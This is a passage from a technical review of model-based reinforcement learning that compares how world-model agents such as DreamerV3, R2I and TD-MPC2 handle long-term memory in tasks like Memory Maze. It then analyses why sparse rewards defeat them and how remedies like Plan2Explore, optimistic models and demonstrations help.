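Here $u_n$ is the input at step $n$, and $A$ and $B$ are learned. If $A$ were the single number 0.99, 37% of an input would remain after 100 steps, compared with almost nothing at 0.9. Because the rule is linear, a computer can process a whole training sequence in parallel. R2I trains on sequences of 1,024 steps.

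In a BSuite task where the agent sees a cue at the start and must act on it at the end, DreamerV3 succeeded with gaps of up to about 30 steps and R2I with gaps of up to about 100. In POPGym, R2I beat DreamerV3 and all 13 PPO networks on the two easier levels of Autoencode and the two harder levels of Repeat Previous. On Concentration, the PPO networks with memory did no better than the one without, while R2I beat them and roughly matched DreamerV3. Samsami and colleagues adjusted the network sizes of R2I and DreamerV3 for POPGym but took the model-free results from the earlier study, so the model-based agents had some advantage.

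### Memory Maze

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduces a task designed around memory. The agent moves through a random maze in first-person view. A coloured border around the image shows which object to find next, and the agent earns a point when it touches that object. The maze stays the same for the whole episode, so an agent that remembers the layout can go straight to each target. Episodes last 1,000 steps in the smallest maze and 4,000 in the largest.

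The best possible scores can be used to estimate how long an agent must remember where an object is. In the smallest maze, an agent with a map reaches 34.8 targets per episode, or one every 29 steps. That maze has three objects, so each becomes the target about once every 86 steps. In the largest maze, which has six objects, each becomes the target about once every 270 steps.

Pasukonis and colleagues tested what a world model remembers by training a separate network to reconstruct a maze's walls from the model's internal state. In the smallest maze, this network got 94.0% of the cells right, compared with 84.1% from a single image and 80.8% from always guessing the average layout. In the largest, the figures were 80.5%, 78.7% and 78.3%, so the model had retained almost nothing about the walls.

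DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, by default began each 48-step training sequence with an empty memory. Carrying the memory over from one sequence to the next raised its score from 20.4 to 31.4 in the second-smallest maze, but only from 4.1 to 5.6 in the largest.

*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) compares newer agents. They include TWISTER, a Dreamer-style agent with a transformer as its memory, and IMPALA, a model-free agent with a recurrent network. In this comparison, DreamerV3 carries its memory over between sequences.

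| Agent | Training steps | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path with a map | none | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human | none | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA, model-free | 100 million | 23.5 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| DreamerV3 | 100 million | 32.7 | 33.0 | 22.1 | 6.0 |
| TWISTER | 100 million | 28.2 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 23.1 |
| R2I | 100 million | 32.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
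| IMPALA, model-free | 400 million | 26.5 | 35.0 | 36.5 | 27.5 |
| R2I | 400 million | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 42.0 |

The human scores come from one person who played ten episodes in each size of maze. After 400 million steps, R2I beat that person in the three smaller mazes but reached 62% of the human score in the largest. At four steps per second, 400 million steps is more than three years of experience.

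### Learning during the episode

In one example from Burchi and colleagues, DreamerV3's model predicts an incoherent scene when the agent returns to its starting position in the maze. A single failure could be due to chance, but the scores in the larger mazes also suggest that the model has this problem.

Their remedy is to keep training during the test. At the start of each episode, the agent copies its trained networks. It updates the copy after every step on a mixture of old training data and data from the current episode, then discards it when the episode ends. This raised R2I's score in the largest maze from 42.0 to 54.1 and TWISTER's from 23.1 to 31.5. DreamerV3's score rose from 22.1 to 32.5 in the second-largest maze but only from 6.0 to 7.9 in the largest.

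Several checks suggest that the gain comes from memory of the episode. Modified R2I's advantage over the unmodified version grew during the episode, reaching 54% more reward per step by step 4,000. In a simplified two-dimensional maze, extra training on old data alone barely changed R2I's score, from 171.6 to 171.7, while the mixture raised it to 244.3. On Atari 100k and the DeepMind Control Suite, where little is hidden, the method made almost no difference to DreamerV3. The method is slow, taking about 39 minutes to compute an episode in the largest maze that represents less than 17 minutes of movement.

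The two-dimensional maze also shows that vision is not the main obstacle. The agent receives a small patch of the map, seen from above, as a list of 75 numbers, yet DreamerV3 scored only 46.2 in the largest maze, compared with 201.0 for a human.

How accurately a model predicts images is a poor measure of its memory. In the largest three-dimensional maze, DreamerV3 predicted 64-frame sequences more accurately than R2I on all four image and video measures that Burchi and colleagues used, but it scored 6.0 on the task and R2I scored 20.3. Most pixels in a first-person view are probably predictable from the last few frames, so a model can do well on these measures without storing the location of an object it saw earlier.

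### DMLab

DMLab's first-person tasks are an older, imperfect test of memory. Pasukonis and colleagues point out that a background skyline lets the agent work out its position without remembering its route. They also note that two recurrent model-free agents, IMPALA and R2D2, had largely solved a set of eight DMLab tasks chosen to test memory.

*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent called NE-Dreamer on four DMLab tasks set in groups of rooms. NE-Dreamer drops the part of DreamerV3 that reconstructs each image. Instead, a transformer reads the history and predicts the next image's embedding, a compact code produced by the image encoder. NE-Dreamer trained for 50 million steps with five seeds, and DreamerV3 and two other Dreamer variants had the same budget and network size, 12 million parameters. NE-Dreamer finished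 well ahead on all four tasks, but the paper gives learning curves without a table of scores, so the exact margin is hard to state.

Removing the transformer, or training it to match the current embedding instead of the next one, eliminated most of the gain. The version that matched the current embedding also had no image reconstruction, so dropping reconstruction cannot by itself explain the improvement. Bredis and colleagues also trained a separate network to reconstruct images from each agent's internal state. In their examples, objects that mattered for the task stayed in NE-Dreamer's images from frame to frame but faded from DreamerV3's.

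### Against model-free agents with memory

The clearest comparison comes from Memory Maze, where DreamerV3 beat the model-free agent IMPALA in the two smaller mazes but lost in the two larger ones. In the largest, IMPALA scored three times as much. Pasukonis and colleagues, who saw the same pattern with DreamerV2, suggest that model-free training pushes a network to store only what helps it earn reward, while world-model training pushes it to store everything it observes. To test whether memory was the bottleneck, they trained DreamerV2 to predict the objects' locations as well. Its score in the second-largest maze rose from 21.4 to 37.3, above IMPALA's 27.5, and in the largest from 5.6 to 14.7, still below IMPALA's 17.7.

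This explanation must be incomplete, because R2I also reconstructs images and beat IMPALA in all four mazes. Its lead in the largest maze was only 1.8 points after 100 million steps, but 14.5 after 400 million. With a suitable memory, a model-based agent can therefore outperform IMPALA, at least for an equal number of steps. IMPALA trained faster in the 2022 study, where one run took 20 hours and one DreamerV2 run took 14 days, though IMPALA used 16 times as many processes to collect data.

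R2I and IMPALA differ in both memory and learning method, so comparing them doesn't separate the effects of the two. The POPGym results help a little with this. PPO with S4D, another state-space memory, had the worst average score of the 13 networks, −0.180, because its weights often grew out of control. A state-space memory is therefore not enough for a high score, though better tuning might have raised the PPO version's score.

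Other experiments do not fairly compare model-based agents with model-free agents that have memory. The only model-free agent that Bredis and colleagues include is DrQ-v2, which has no recurrent memory, so their DMLab results show how world models compare with one another. POBAX includes no model-based agent, and STORI tested no model-free agent on its Atari games with hidden screens. Six and colleagues ran both DreamerV3 and a recurrent PPO on the same small grid tasks, for 1,000 episodes each. DreamerV3 beat PPO on a task that involves unlocking a door, but it started with ten human-collected demonstrations in its stored experience, which may have mattered more than its memory.

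### Memory, exploration and rare reward

Pasukonis and colleagues start the agent at random places in the maze to keep exploration easy. It sometimes begins close to the right object, so it soon learns to walk towards objects it can see. They contrast this with older memory tasks in which the agent starts far from the goal and may fail because it never gets there.

Even so, memory and reward are linked in Memory Maze. In the largest maze, an agent with a map earns a point every 46 steps, while DreamerV3, with 6.0 points per episode, earns one about every 670 steps. At that pace each of the six objects is the target only about once per episode, so the agent gets little practice at returning to a place it has found before. Forgetting therefore makes rewards less frequent, which gives the agent less to learn from. The larger mazes also have more objects, more rooms and longer episodes, so lower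 scores in them cannot be attributed only to how long the agent must remember.

Remembering and reasoning are just as hard to separate. Six and colleagues gave a planner the true rules of Minesweeper and a belief updated by the rule above. The planner still failed on the two harder levels, where a win takes 30 or 54 safe clicks in a row.

Bredis and colleagues describe the DMLab tasks as combining hidden information with sparse rewards. NE-Dreamer may score higher there because it remembers more, or because it reaches the first rewards sooner and so has more to learn from. Learning curves alone would look the same in either case, but the pictures drawn from its internal state support the memory explanation.

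## Experiments that make rewards sparse

To separate the effect of rare rewards from that of hidden information, researchers have changed only how often a task gives rewards, or compared the rewards an agent received with those its model predicted.

A model-based agent can fail on sparse rewards in three ways. It may never reach a reward, so its model has no rewards to learn from. It may reach a few rewards but train a reward model that fails to predict them. Or the reward model may be accurate but useless to the planner, because every plan it considers earns zero reward. All three failures can produce a success rate of 0%, so that number alone can't distinguish them.

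Most of the experiments use simulated robot arms. *DrS* (2024), a paper on learning dense rewards for long tasks, makes the semi-sparse reward depend on the stage of the task:

$$R(s) = k \quad \text{when state } s \text{ is at stage } k$$

For example, an arm that has to stack one cube on another might receive a reward of 1 while reaching for the cube, 2 while holding it and 3 once the cube is in place. The arm gets a reward at every step, but its value changes only twice. López Escoriza, Hansen and colleagues (2025) also start from stage rewards like these in *Multi-Stage Manipulation with Demonstration-Augmented Reward, Policy, and World Model Learning*. They point out that a simulator can easily check whether a gripper holds an object, whereas a good dense reward for a long task is hard to design.

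### Rewards the agent never reaches

To check whether an agent fails only because it never finds a reward, researchers can give it successful episodes from another source. If the agent then learns the task, its earlier failure was due to exploration.

*DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) includes a test of this kind with MBPO on two tasks. In Hand, a simulated robot hand turns a block to one target orientation after another. In RoboDesk, an arm pushes one block into a bin, pushes another off the table and presses a button, in that order. Both tasks pay a dense reward plus a bonus of 300 for each completed goal. When MBPO started from scratch, it got no meaningful reward signal in either task. Lee and colleagues then filled its stored experience with episodes from fully trained DreamerV3 agents, using 100 episodes for Hand and 68 for RoboDesk.

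MBPO still failed at both tasks even though its data now contained the bonuses, so finding the reward was not the only obstacle. When Lee and colleagues also spread each bonus over neighbouring steps in the training data, MBPO learned to reach the first orientation in Hand, which suggests that its reward model was part of the problem.

### Rewards the model fails to predict

Lee and colleagues plotted the rewards DreamerV3 received during an episode next to the ones its reward model predicted. They used Hand, RoboDesk, Earthmoving and Crafter. In Earthmoving, a wheel loader picks up rocks and dumps them into a truck. Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft that gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent achieves each of 22 goals, such as collecting water or mining a diamond. In every task except Crafter, dense rewards guide the agent towards the rare ones, so it reaches some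 of them and the reward model has examples to learn from.

The reward models still missed many of the rare rewards, and the policies failed at the same points. In RoboDesk, the model did not reliably detect when the agent completed the second goal, and the agent got stuck after learning the first. In Earthmoving, the model missed the rewards for dumping rocks into the truck, and the agent often dropped them outside it. In Crafter, DreamerV3's model missed most of the rewards for the 19 goals that agents ever achieved. The learning curves come from three seeds per task.

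Lee and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to timing. Suppose an episode gives a reward of 1 at step 4 and 0 at every other step. A model that predicts the reward one step late is wrong at steps 4 and 5, so its total squared error is 2, while a model that always predicts zero has a total of only 1. In RoboDesk, the camera does not clearly show when the block first touches the bin, so the model often can't predict the exact step.

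This explanation is incomplete because a model can also predict part of the reward. If contact is equally likely at any of five steps, squared error is lowest when the model predicts 0.2 at each step, and these predictions still add up to 1.

The scale on which the model predicts rewards may explain why the reward disappears. DreamerV3's reward model learns the symlog of the reward, which is $\ln(x+1)$ for a positive reward $x$, so that it can handle both large and small rewards. A one-in-five chance of a 300-point bonus has an average symlog of 1.14. Converting this back to points gives about 2, although the true average is 60. Over the five steps, the model would predict about 11 points in total instead of 300.

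An experiment on RoboDesk is consistent with this. Lee and colleagues trained the reward model on symlog targets with different loss functions, and its predictions stayed poor with both squared error and DreamerV3's own loss. Absolute error made the agent perform much worse. A model minimises absolute error by predicting the median, and the median of a bonus that has a one-in-five chance of appearing is zero.

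The shortage of training examples with rare rewards also explains part of the failure. In another RoboDesk experiment, Lee and colleagues made half of the training sequences contain a rare reward. The agent did better than standard DreamerV3 but learned more slowly than with smoothed rewards. The failure does not seem to come from too small a reward network, since enlarging it from four layers of 768 units to six layers of 1,280 made almost no difference.

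Failing to predict a reward does more harm in some algorithms than in others. In the version of DreamerV3 that Lee and colleagues used, the value function learned only from predicted rewards, so it also missed any reward that the model failed to predict. TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, learns its value function from the real rewards in its stored experience, so its planner can still choose actions that lead to a reward its reward model misses.

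The Crafter results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the game has both randomness and hidden information. Lee and colleagues call it deterministic and fully observable, to show that reward prediction can fail even without these difficulties, but some creatures move at random and the agent sees only the part of the map around it. Only the first success at each goal earns a reward, so collecting a second sapling can look the same as collecting the first and earn nothing. The model therefore needs memory to predict the reward.

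Lee and colleagues counted a reward as predicted if the model's output at the exact step was more than half of the true reward, or half of the smoothed reward for the model trained on smoothed rewards. Gaussian smoothing spreads a reward of 1 over neighbouring steps, which lowers the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.07. By this measure, the model trained on smoothed rewards predicted 15 of the 19 goals better, but the lower threshold may explain part of the improvement. The agent also played worse in Crafter with Gaussian smoothing, so better reward predictions did not guarantee a better policy.

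### Plans that all score zero

Suppose that the reward model makes no mistakes at all. TD-MPC2's planner can still fail, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLOPE*, explain. The planner chooses an action as follows:

1. It samples many action sequences from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. In Li and colleagues' simulations, each sequence is three steps long.
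2. It runs each sequence through the world model and gives it a score $J$, which is the sum of the predicted rewards and the learned value of the final state.
3. It keeps the $k$ sequences with the highest scores.
4. It averages these sequences, giving sequence $i$ the weight $e^{\kappa J_i}$, where the constant $\kappa$ sets how much a better score counts. The average becomes the new mean, and the spread of the kept sequences becomes the new standard deviation.
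5. It samples again from the new distribution. After six rounds in most tasks, it executes the first action of the plan.

Written as a formula, the new mean is

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{\kappa J_i}\, a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{\kappa J_i}}$$

where $a_i$ is the $i$-th kept sequence.

In a simple example, a gripper can move towards an object (positive actions) or away from it (negative actions). Each plan is a single action, the planner samples five of them and keeps the best three, and $\kappa$ is 1. With a dense reward for progress, the score increases with the action. With a sparse reward and an object too far away to reach within the plan, every true score is zero, so the planner ranks the actions only by small errors in its networks.

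| Sampled action | Score with dense reward | Score with sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −1.6 | 0.002 |
| −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.000 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.001 |

With the dense reward, the planner keeps the actions 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and weights them by 1.22, 2.72 and 6.05. The new mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation falls from 0.59 to 0.28, so the next round searches among actions that move the gripper towards the object.

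With the sparse reward, the planner keeps −0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 only because the networks' errors gave them the highest scores. Their weights are nearly equal (1.002, 1.003 and 1.001), so the new mean is almost the plain average, 0.07, and the standard deviation is still large, at 0.69. If the errors had favoured the first three actions in the table, the mean would have been −0.33. Repeating the procedure doesn't help, because each round averages another arbitrary selection. A perfect reward model would give five scores of exactly zero, which are no more informative.

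The learned value of the final state is supposed to prevent this. Suppose the gripper is 50 steps from success, the reward for success is 1 and the discount is 0.95, as in Li and colleagues' simulations. With a perfect value function, a three-step plan that makes progress scores 0.081, and a plan that wastes all three steps scores 0.069. The weights in step 4 would be nearly equal, but step 3 depends only on which plan ranks higher, so this small difference could guide the planner if the network's errors were even smaller. However, the value function has to learn these differences from successes, so it can't learn them if the agent never succeeds.

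Li and colleagues plotted the rewards that trained models predicted across many states, and TD-MPC2's predictions were almost flat. An accurate model would also produce a flat surface, because the plots include only states where the true reward is zero. The plots show that the reward model did not guide the planner, but not whether it would have predicted a reward for success. When Li and colleagues trained the reward model on a denser signal built from the agent's own value estimates, agents with the same demonstrations succeeded substantially more often. This is better evidence that flat predictions limited the planner, though a denser signal may also be easier for the model to predict.

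### One algorithm with different rewards

Li and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 with sparse rewards on 20 robot tasks from four suites (ManiSkill3, Meta-World, Robosuite and Adroit), and it failed on every task. The agents received camera images and readings from the robot itself, and they made five runs of 500,000 steps on each task.

TD-MPC2 can learn such tasks under easier conditions. The other methods in the study used demonstrations (recordings of successful behaviour), which Li and colleagues collected from a TD-MPC2 agent trained with dense rewards and the full state of the simulator. The TD-MPC2 agent that failed had sparse rewards and had to find the objects in camera images, so part of the difference may come from vision rather than sparse rewards.

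DEMO3, introduced by López Escoriza and colleagues, allows a better comparison because Li and colleagues ran it both with stage rewards and with only the sparse reward for success. DEMO3 builds on TD-MPC2 and trains a classifier for each stage to estimate, from the current state, whether the agent will reach a later stage. It adds a scaled version of this estimate to the stage reward, so the reward also varies within a stage. The table shows average success rates on Li and colleagues' ManiSkill3 tasks, including results for MoDem, another method that adds demonstrations to this kind of planner.

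| Method | Demonstrations | Reward from the environment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | None | Sparse | 0% |
| MoDem | 5 to 100 per task | Sparse | 55.0% |
| DEMO3 | 5 to 100 per task | Sparse | 54.8% |
| DEMO3 | 5 to 100 per task | Semi-sparse, by stage | 74.0% |

Removing the stage rewards lowered DEMO3's score by 19 percentage points. Both versions used the same demonstrations and planner, so this is the study's cleanest estimate of how much a denser reward helps. The gap between DEMO3 with stage rewards and TD-MPC2 was far larger, at 74 points.

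Most of that gap probably comes from demonstrations. Li and colleagues rebuilt MoDem on top of TD-MPC2, so the two methods use the same planner, and both learned from the same sparse reward. MoDem first trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, uses that policy to collect data for its world model, then keeps learning from a mixture of demonstrations and new experience. These changes raised the success rate from 0% to 55%.

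López Escoriza and colleagues ran 16 tasks with five seeds each and averaged the final success rates by suite. Their results show how much information the demonstrations contain. One of their comparison methods, behaviour cloning, copies the demonstrated actions and does not learn from rewards.

| Suite | Stages per task | TD-MPC2 | Behaviour cloning | MoDem | DEMO3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill3, robot arm | 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 33.8% | 76.4% |
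| Meta-World | 2 | 16.0% | 18.0% | 71.4% | 78.0% |
| ManiSkill3, humanoid | 3 | 16.7% | 24.0% | 41.7% | 92.0% |
| Robosuite | 1 | 0.0% | 31.0% | 25.3% | 87.5% |

Behaviour cloning beat TD-MPC2 in all four suites, although by only two points in Meta-World. The comparison between TD-MPC2 and the other methods therefore mixes the effects of reward density and prior data, and cannot show how much sparse rewards alone reduce performance.

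TD-MPC2 also scored 0% on the three-stage tasks with a robot arm. Stage rewards bring the next increase closer, but the reward stays constant within a stage, so the planner's short plans still tie on reward unless one crosses into the next stage. López Escoriza and colleagues make a similar point about subgoals that are too far apart. TD-MPC2 succeeded 16.7% of the time on the humanoid tasks, which also have three stages, so the number of stages alone does not determine how hard a task is.

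Baseline scores can also depend on how researchers implement a method. The two groups reported similar results for DEMO3 with stage rewards on the arm tasks, 76.4% and 74.0%. For MoDem, López Escoriza and colleagues report 33.8%, while Li and colleagues report 55.0% on their own ManiSkill3 tasks with the sparse reward. This 21-point difference is about as large as the effect of removing DEMO3's stage rewards, so comparisons between the studies are unreliable.

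The comparison between MoDem and TD-MPC2 lacks a control in which TD-MPC2 has demonstrations in its stored experience but none of MoDem's extra training phases. *MoDem* (2022) includes a similar control for the older TD-MPC, on sparse tasks from Adroit and Meta-World and on dense tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Adding demonstrations to TD-MPC did not match the full method on either kind of task. How the demonstrations are used therefore matters even when the reward is dense, so MoDem's advantage over TD-MPC2 cannot be attributed entirely to better handling of sparse rewards.

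In a separate test, Li and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 and their own method on fully sparse tasks without demonstrations or other prior data. Their method learned to succeed, while TD-MPC2's returns stayed near zero. The lack of demonstrations therefore does not fully explain TD-MPC2's failure.

### Model-free agents on sparse tasks

A model-free agent has neither a reward model nor a planner, so it cannot miss rewards the way DreamerV3 does or average noise the way TD-MPC2 does. But it still has to find a reward before it can learn. If model-free agents fail just as badly on the same tasks, the main difficulty is exploration rather than the world model.

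Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, trained model-free agents on dense-reward and sparse-reward versions of several tasks. They mainly studied whether a coding agent can write a good policy after reading an environment's source code, but the model-free results are a useful control because the versions of each task had the same dynamics, observations and actions and differed only in reward.

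They used three kinds of task:

- **SMAC (StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge):** a team of agents fights a battle in the video game StarCraft II. The dense reward pays for damage and kills, and the sparse one depends only on the result of the battle. The model-free learner was QMIX, which trains the whole team together.
- **MiniGrid's DoorKey:** the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The usual reward is sparse, so Zhang, Cui and colleagues added a dense version. The learner was DQN.
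- **LunarLander, from a suite called Box2D:** the agent lands a spacecraft, in this case with wind. The dense reward depends on position, speed, angle and fuel. The sparse one is 100 for a landing, −100 for a crash and 0 if time runs out. The learner was PPO.

The table lists average win rates in SMAC, success rates in DoorKey and total rewards per episode in LunarLander, over three seeds.

| Task | Model-free learner | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
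|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, 8 marines against 9 | QMIX | 94.8% | 0% |
| SMAC, 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | QMIX | 69.8% | 0% |
| SMAC, mixed team of 8 against 9 | QMIX | 6.3% | 0% |
| SMAC, corridor | QMIX | 0% | 0% |
| DoorKey | DQN | 11.7% | 0% |
| LunarLander with wind | PPO | 148.4 points | −18.7 points |

The fall from 94.8% to 0% is the clearest evidence that sparse rewards can make an agent without a world model fail. The battles were still winnable, since programs that the coding agent wrote won every evaluation battle on three of the four maps with the sparse reward, and 55.7% on the map with nine enemy marines. But the coding agent could read the rules, so it didn't need rewards to discover that shooting an enemy is useful.

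The dense and sparse LunarLander scores use different scales, so they can't be compared directly. With the sparse reward, PPO averaged −18.7, which means it had 18.7 more crashes than landings per 100 episodes and landed in at most 41% of them. The coding agent's programs averaged 97.3, so they landed in at least 97% of episodes. It is unclear how much the sparse reward hurt PPO, because its landing rate can't be calculated from its dense-reward score of 148.4.

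In DoorKey, adding a dense reward raised DQN's success rate only from 0% to 11.7%. Zhang, Cui and colleagues based this reward on the agent's distance to its current subgoal, which was the key, then the door, then the goal. For an agent seven squares from the key, a step closer added about 0.032 to the reward and a step away subtracted about 0.015. Hidden information doesn't seem to explain the failure with the sparse reward, because DQN also scored 0% when it could see the whole grid. These results make DQN a weak baseline for the task, and a better model-free agent might have learned from the sparse reward.

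The model-based agent, DreamerV3, did much better than this weak baseline on two MiniGrid tasks. On the ordinary sparse DoorKey, it reached 80% success in all three runs after an average of 400,000 steps, while DQN never did in 10 million. In the FourRooms maze, DreamerV3 reached 80% after an average of 3.1 million steps, and DQN again never did. DQN did better on a third MiniGrid task, in which the agent has to avoid moving obstacles. It reached 80% in all three runs after about 533,000 steps, while DreamerV3 did so in only one run, after 3.5 million.

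Li and colleagues' tests on a physical robot arm compare model-based and model-free methods under more similar conditions. All the agents learned from a sparse reward for about an hour, and a human operator could take over when a robot went wrong. Soft actor-critic, the model-free method, pressed a button in 45% of trials but never pushed a cube to its target or picked one up. MoDem, a model-based method, pressed the button in 65% of trials, pushed the cube to its target in 15% and picked it up in 35%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so MoDem had only four more successes than soft actor-critic on the button task, but seven more on picking up the cube.

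Sparse rewards therefore harm both kinds of agent, and in several of these comparisons the model-based agent performed better. But none of the studies trained a model-based and a model-free agent on both the dense and the sparse version of the same task. Zhang, Cui and colleagues came close. They trained DreamerV3 on the ordinary versions of DoorKey (sparse) and LunarLander (dense), but not on the versions whose rewards they had changed. Four more sets of runs, with DreamerV3 on dense DoorKey, on sparse LunarLander with wind, and on dense and sparse versions of a SMAC battle, would show whether sparse rewards hurt an agent more or less when it has a world model.

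## Tests of remedies for sparse rewards

An agent that never reaches a reward needs to explore better or see an example of success. A reward model that misses rare rewards needs an easier target to learn, and a planner whose candidate plans all score zero needs some signal of progress before the reward. Researchers have built and tested remedies for each failure, and the results give some evidence of which failure matters most.

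### Seeking what the models disagree about

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, had an agent explore without any reward at all. Their method, Plan2Explore, adds five small networks to a Dreamer world model. Each one predicts a compact code for the next image from the current state and action. Where the agent has little experience, the predictions differ, and their variance becomes the reward for an exploration policy:

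$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(s,a) - \bar\mu(s,a)\big)^2$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction, and $K$ is 5. The exploration policy trains on imagined rollouts, so it can seek out places the agent has never visited. Disagreement also avoids the noisy-spot problem that Chua and colleagues described, because with enough data all five networks predict the same average outcome. A gusty corner then no longer gets a bonus, even though the gusts stay unpredictable.

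After exploring, the Plan2Explore agent receives the reward function, uses it to label its stored data, and trains a policy inside the model without acting in the environment again. On 20 Control Suite tasks with camera input, three seeds and 3.5 million steps, Plan2Explore averaged 564 points out of 1,000. Dreamer, which had rewards throughout, averaged 695, and an agent that collected its data with random actions averaged 342. The tasks below include the suite's sparse-reward tasks and two on which Plan2Explore did badly.

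| Task | Random exploration | Plan2Explore | Dreamer with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 660 | 963 | 963 |
| Cart-pole balance, sparse | 764 | 860 | 927 |
| Cart-pole swing-up, sparse | 95 | 603 | 790 |
| Reacher, hard | 4 | 67 | 438 |
| Finger turn, hard | 464 | 271 | 436 |

Random actions did fairly well on the first two tasks, so their rewards are sparse but easy to find. The swing-up task does test exploration, and Plan2Explore succeeded at it. Plan2Explore did far worse than Dreamer on the last two tasks, where the agent must hit a small target, probably because a policy that seeks novelty has little reason to spend time near one particular spot.

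Plan2Explore did much worse on robot-arm tasks. In *Second Thoughts*, Tran and Yu (2026) ran it on ten Meta-World tasks that reward only success. Its success rate averaged 5%, and it never succeeded on six of the tasks, while DreamerV3 averaged 24%.

Li and colleagues instead added a novelty bonus to the task reward of MoDem, which starts from demonstrations. They tested three bonuses on two ManiSkill3 tasks on which MoDem did poorly. The first was disagreement among five dynamics networks, as in Plan2Explore, and the second was disagreement among five value networks. The third, called RND, was the error of a network trained to copy a fixed random one, which is large for unfamiliar states. On Pick Place, dynamics disagreement and RND raised the success rate substantially, while value disagreement helped only a little. On Peg Insertion, the agent did worse with any of the three bonuses than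 with MoDem alone. Li and colleagues suggest that only a narrow range of careful movements gets the peg into the hole, and that a novelty bonus draws the agent away from the movements in the demonstrations.

### Biasing the model towards rewarding outcomes

Mete and colleagues wanted exploration to serve the task. An agent that avoids an action can keep a wrong model of it for ever, and Kumar and Becker's answer in 1982 was to favour models that promise more reward. Mete and colleagues turned this idea into an extra loss for the world model:

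$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{opt}} = -\alpha \sum_{\ell} A_\ell \log p(s_{\ell+1} \mid s_\ell, a_\ell) \; - \; \eta \sum_{\ell} H\big(p(\cdot \mid s_\ell, a_\ell)\big)$$

The sums run over the steps of an imagined rollout. $A_\ell$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the rollout turned out from step $\ell$ than the value function predicted. $H$ is the entropy, or spread, of the predicted outcomes, and the second term keeps that spread from becoming too small. The loss has the same form as the one that trains Dreamer's policy, but it adjusts the probabilities of outcomes instead of actions.

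Suppose the model gives a door a 5% chance of opening when the agent pushes it, and an open door is worth 1. The value function then predicts 0.05. When an imagined push opens the door, the advantage is 0.95, and the loss makes that outcome more likely in the model. When the imagined door stays shut, the advantage is −0.05, and the loss makes that outcome slightly less likely. Both updates raise the estimated chance of success, so the policy is more likely to push the real door. If the real door stays shut, the model's ordinary loss corrects the estimate.

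The bias has to be mild. Mete and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.0001, and the agent did poorly on sparse cart-pole when $\alpha$ was 0.1. The table compares DreamerV3 with its optimistic version, which they ran with ten seeds.

| Task | DreamerV3, mean | Optimistic, mean | DreamerV3, median | Optimistic, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 894 | 1,676 | 100 | 100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
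| Cart-pole swing-up, sparse, from state | 664 | 747 | 762 | 784 |
| Cart-pole swing-up, sparse, from images | 752 | 796 | 757 | 791 |
| Acrobot swing-up, sparse, from state | 8 | 35 | 2 | 28 |
| Acrobot swing-up, sparse, from images | 14 | 39 | 0 | 36 |

The mean score on Private Eye nearly doubled, but the median stayed at 100, so a minority of runs produced the gain. Both means are under 3% of a human's score. On cart-pole, DreamerV3 already did well, and the optimistic version mostly improved the weaker runs. Acrobot had the largest relative improvement, but its score of 39 out of 1,000 is still close to failure.

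Freeway shows a limit of the method, which is that the advantage depends on predicted rewards. If the chicken has never crossed the road, the reward model has only zeros to learn from, so no imagined outcome beats expectations and the optimistic loss has nothing to favour. Kumar and Becker did not face this problem because only the transitions were unknown in their setting. The optimistic version of STORM averaged 6.4 points on Freeway with a median of 0, consistent with one run of about 32 points and four of 0. In the successful run, the agent probably crossed the road by luck and then learned quickly.

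In longer runs of 40 million samples, optimistic DreamerV3 again nearly doubled DreamerV3's mean score on Private Eye. On Montezuma's Revenge it reached DreamerV3's score with fewer samples but did not exceed it. Optimism also raised the average human-normalised score on Atari 100k from 97% to 153%, but Private Eye contributed almost nothing to the gain.

### Demonstrations

Exploration matters less if the agent starts with examples of success. The tests in *MoDem* gave each agent five demonstrations and 100,000 steps, about an hour of robot time on the Adroit hand tasks. MoDem trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then uses it, with some noise added to its actions, to collect the first data for the world model and the value function. TD-MPC normally collects these data with random actions, which would almost never touch the right object. Later training samples heavily from the demonstrations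 at first and less over time.

MoDem reached an average success rate of 53% on three sparse Adroit tasks, where none of the other methods made progress. It also solved all 15 sparse Meta-World tasks, while FERM, a model-free method given the same demonstrations, solved only a few. Imitation alone did not work with five demonstrations, even with a pretrained vision network.

One experiment suggests that exploration was the main obstacle. MoDem learned the Adroit tasks even from a single demonstration, though more slowly. One demonstration provides very little data for fitting a model, but it leads the agent to the reward. The number of episodes the imitation policy collected also made little difference.

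Even with demonstrations, MoDem failed nearly half the time on the five ManiSkill3 tasks that Li and colleagues chose. DEMO3, which adds stage rewards and classifiers that estimate progress, did better. Without the stage rewards it only matched MoDem, so the classifiers alone did not help on those tasks.

### Smoothing the reward

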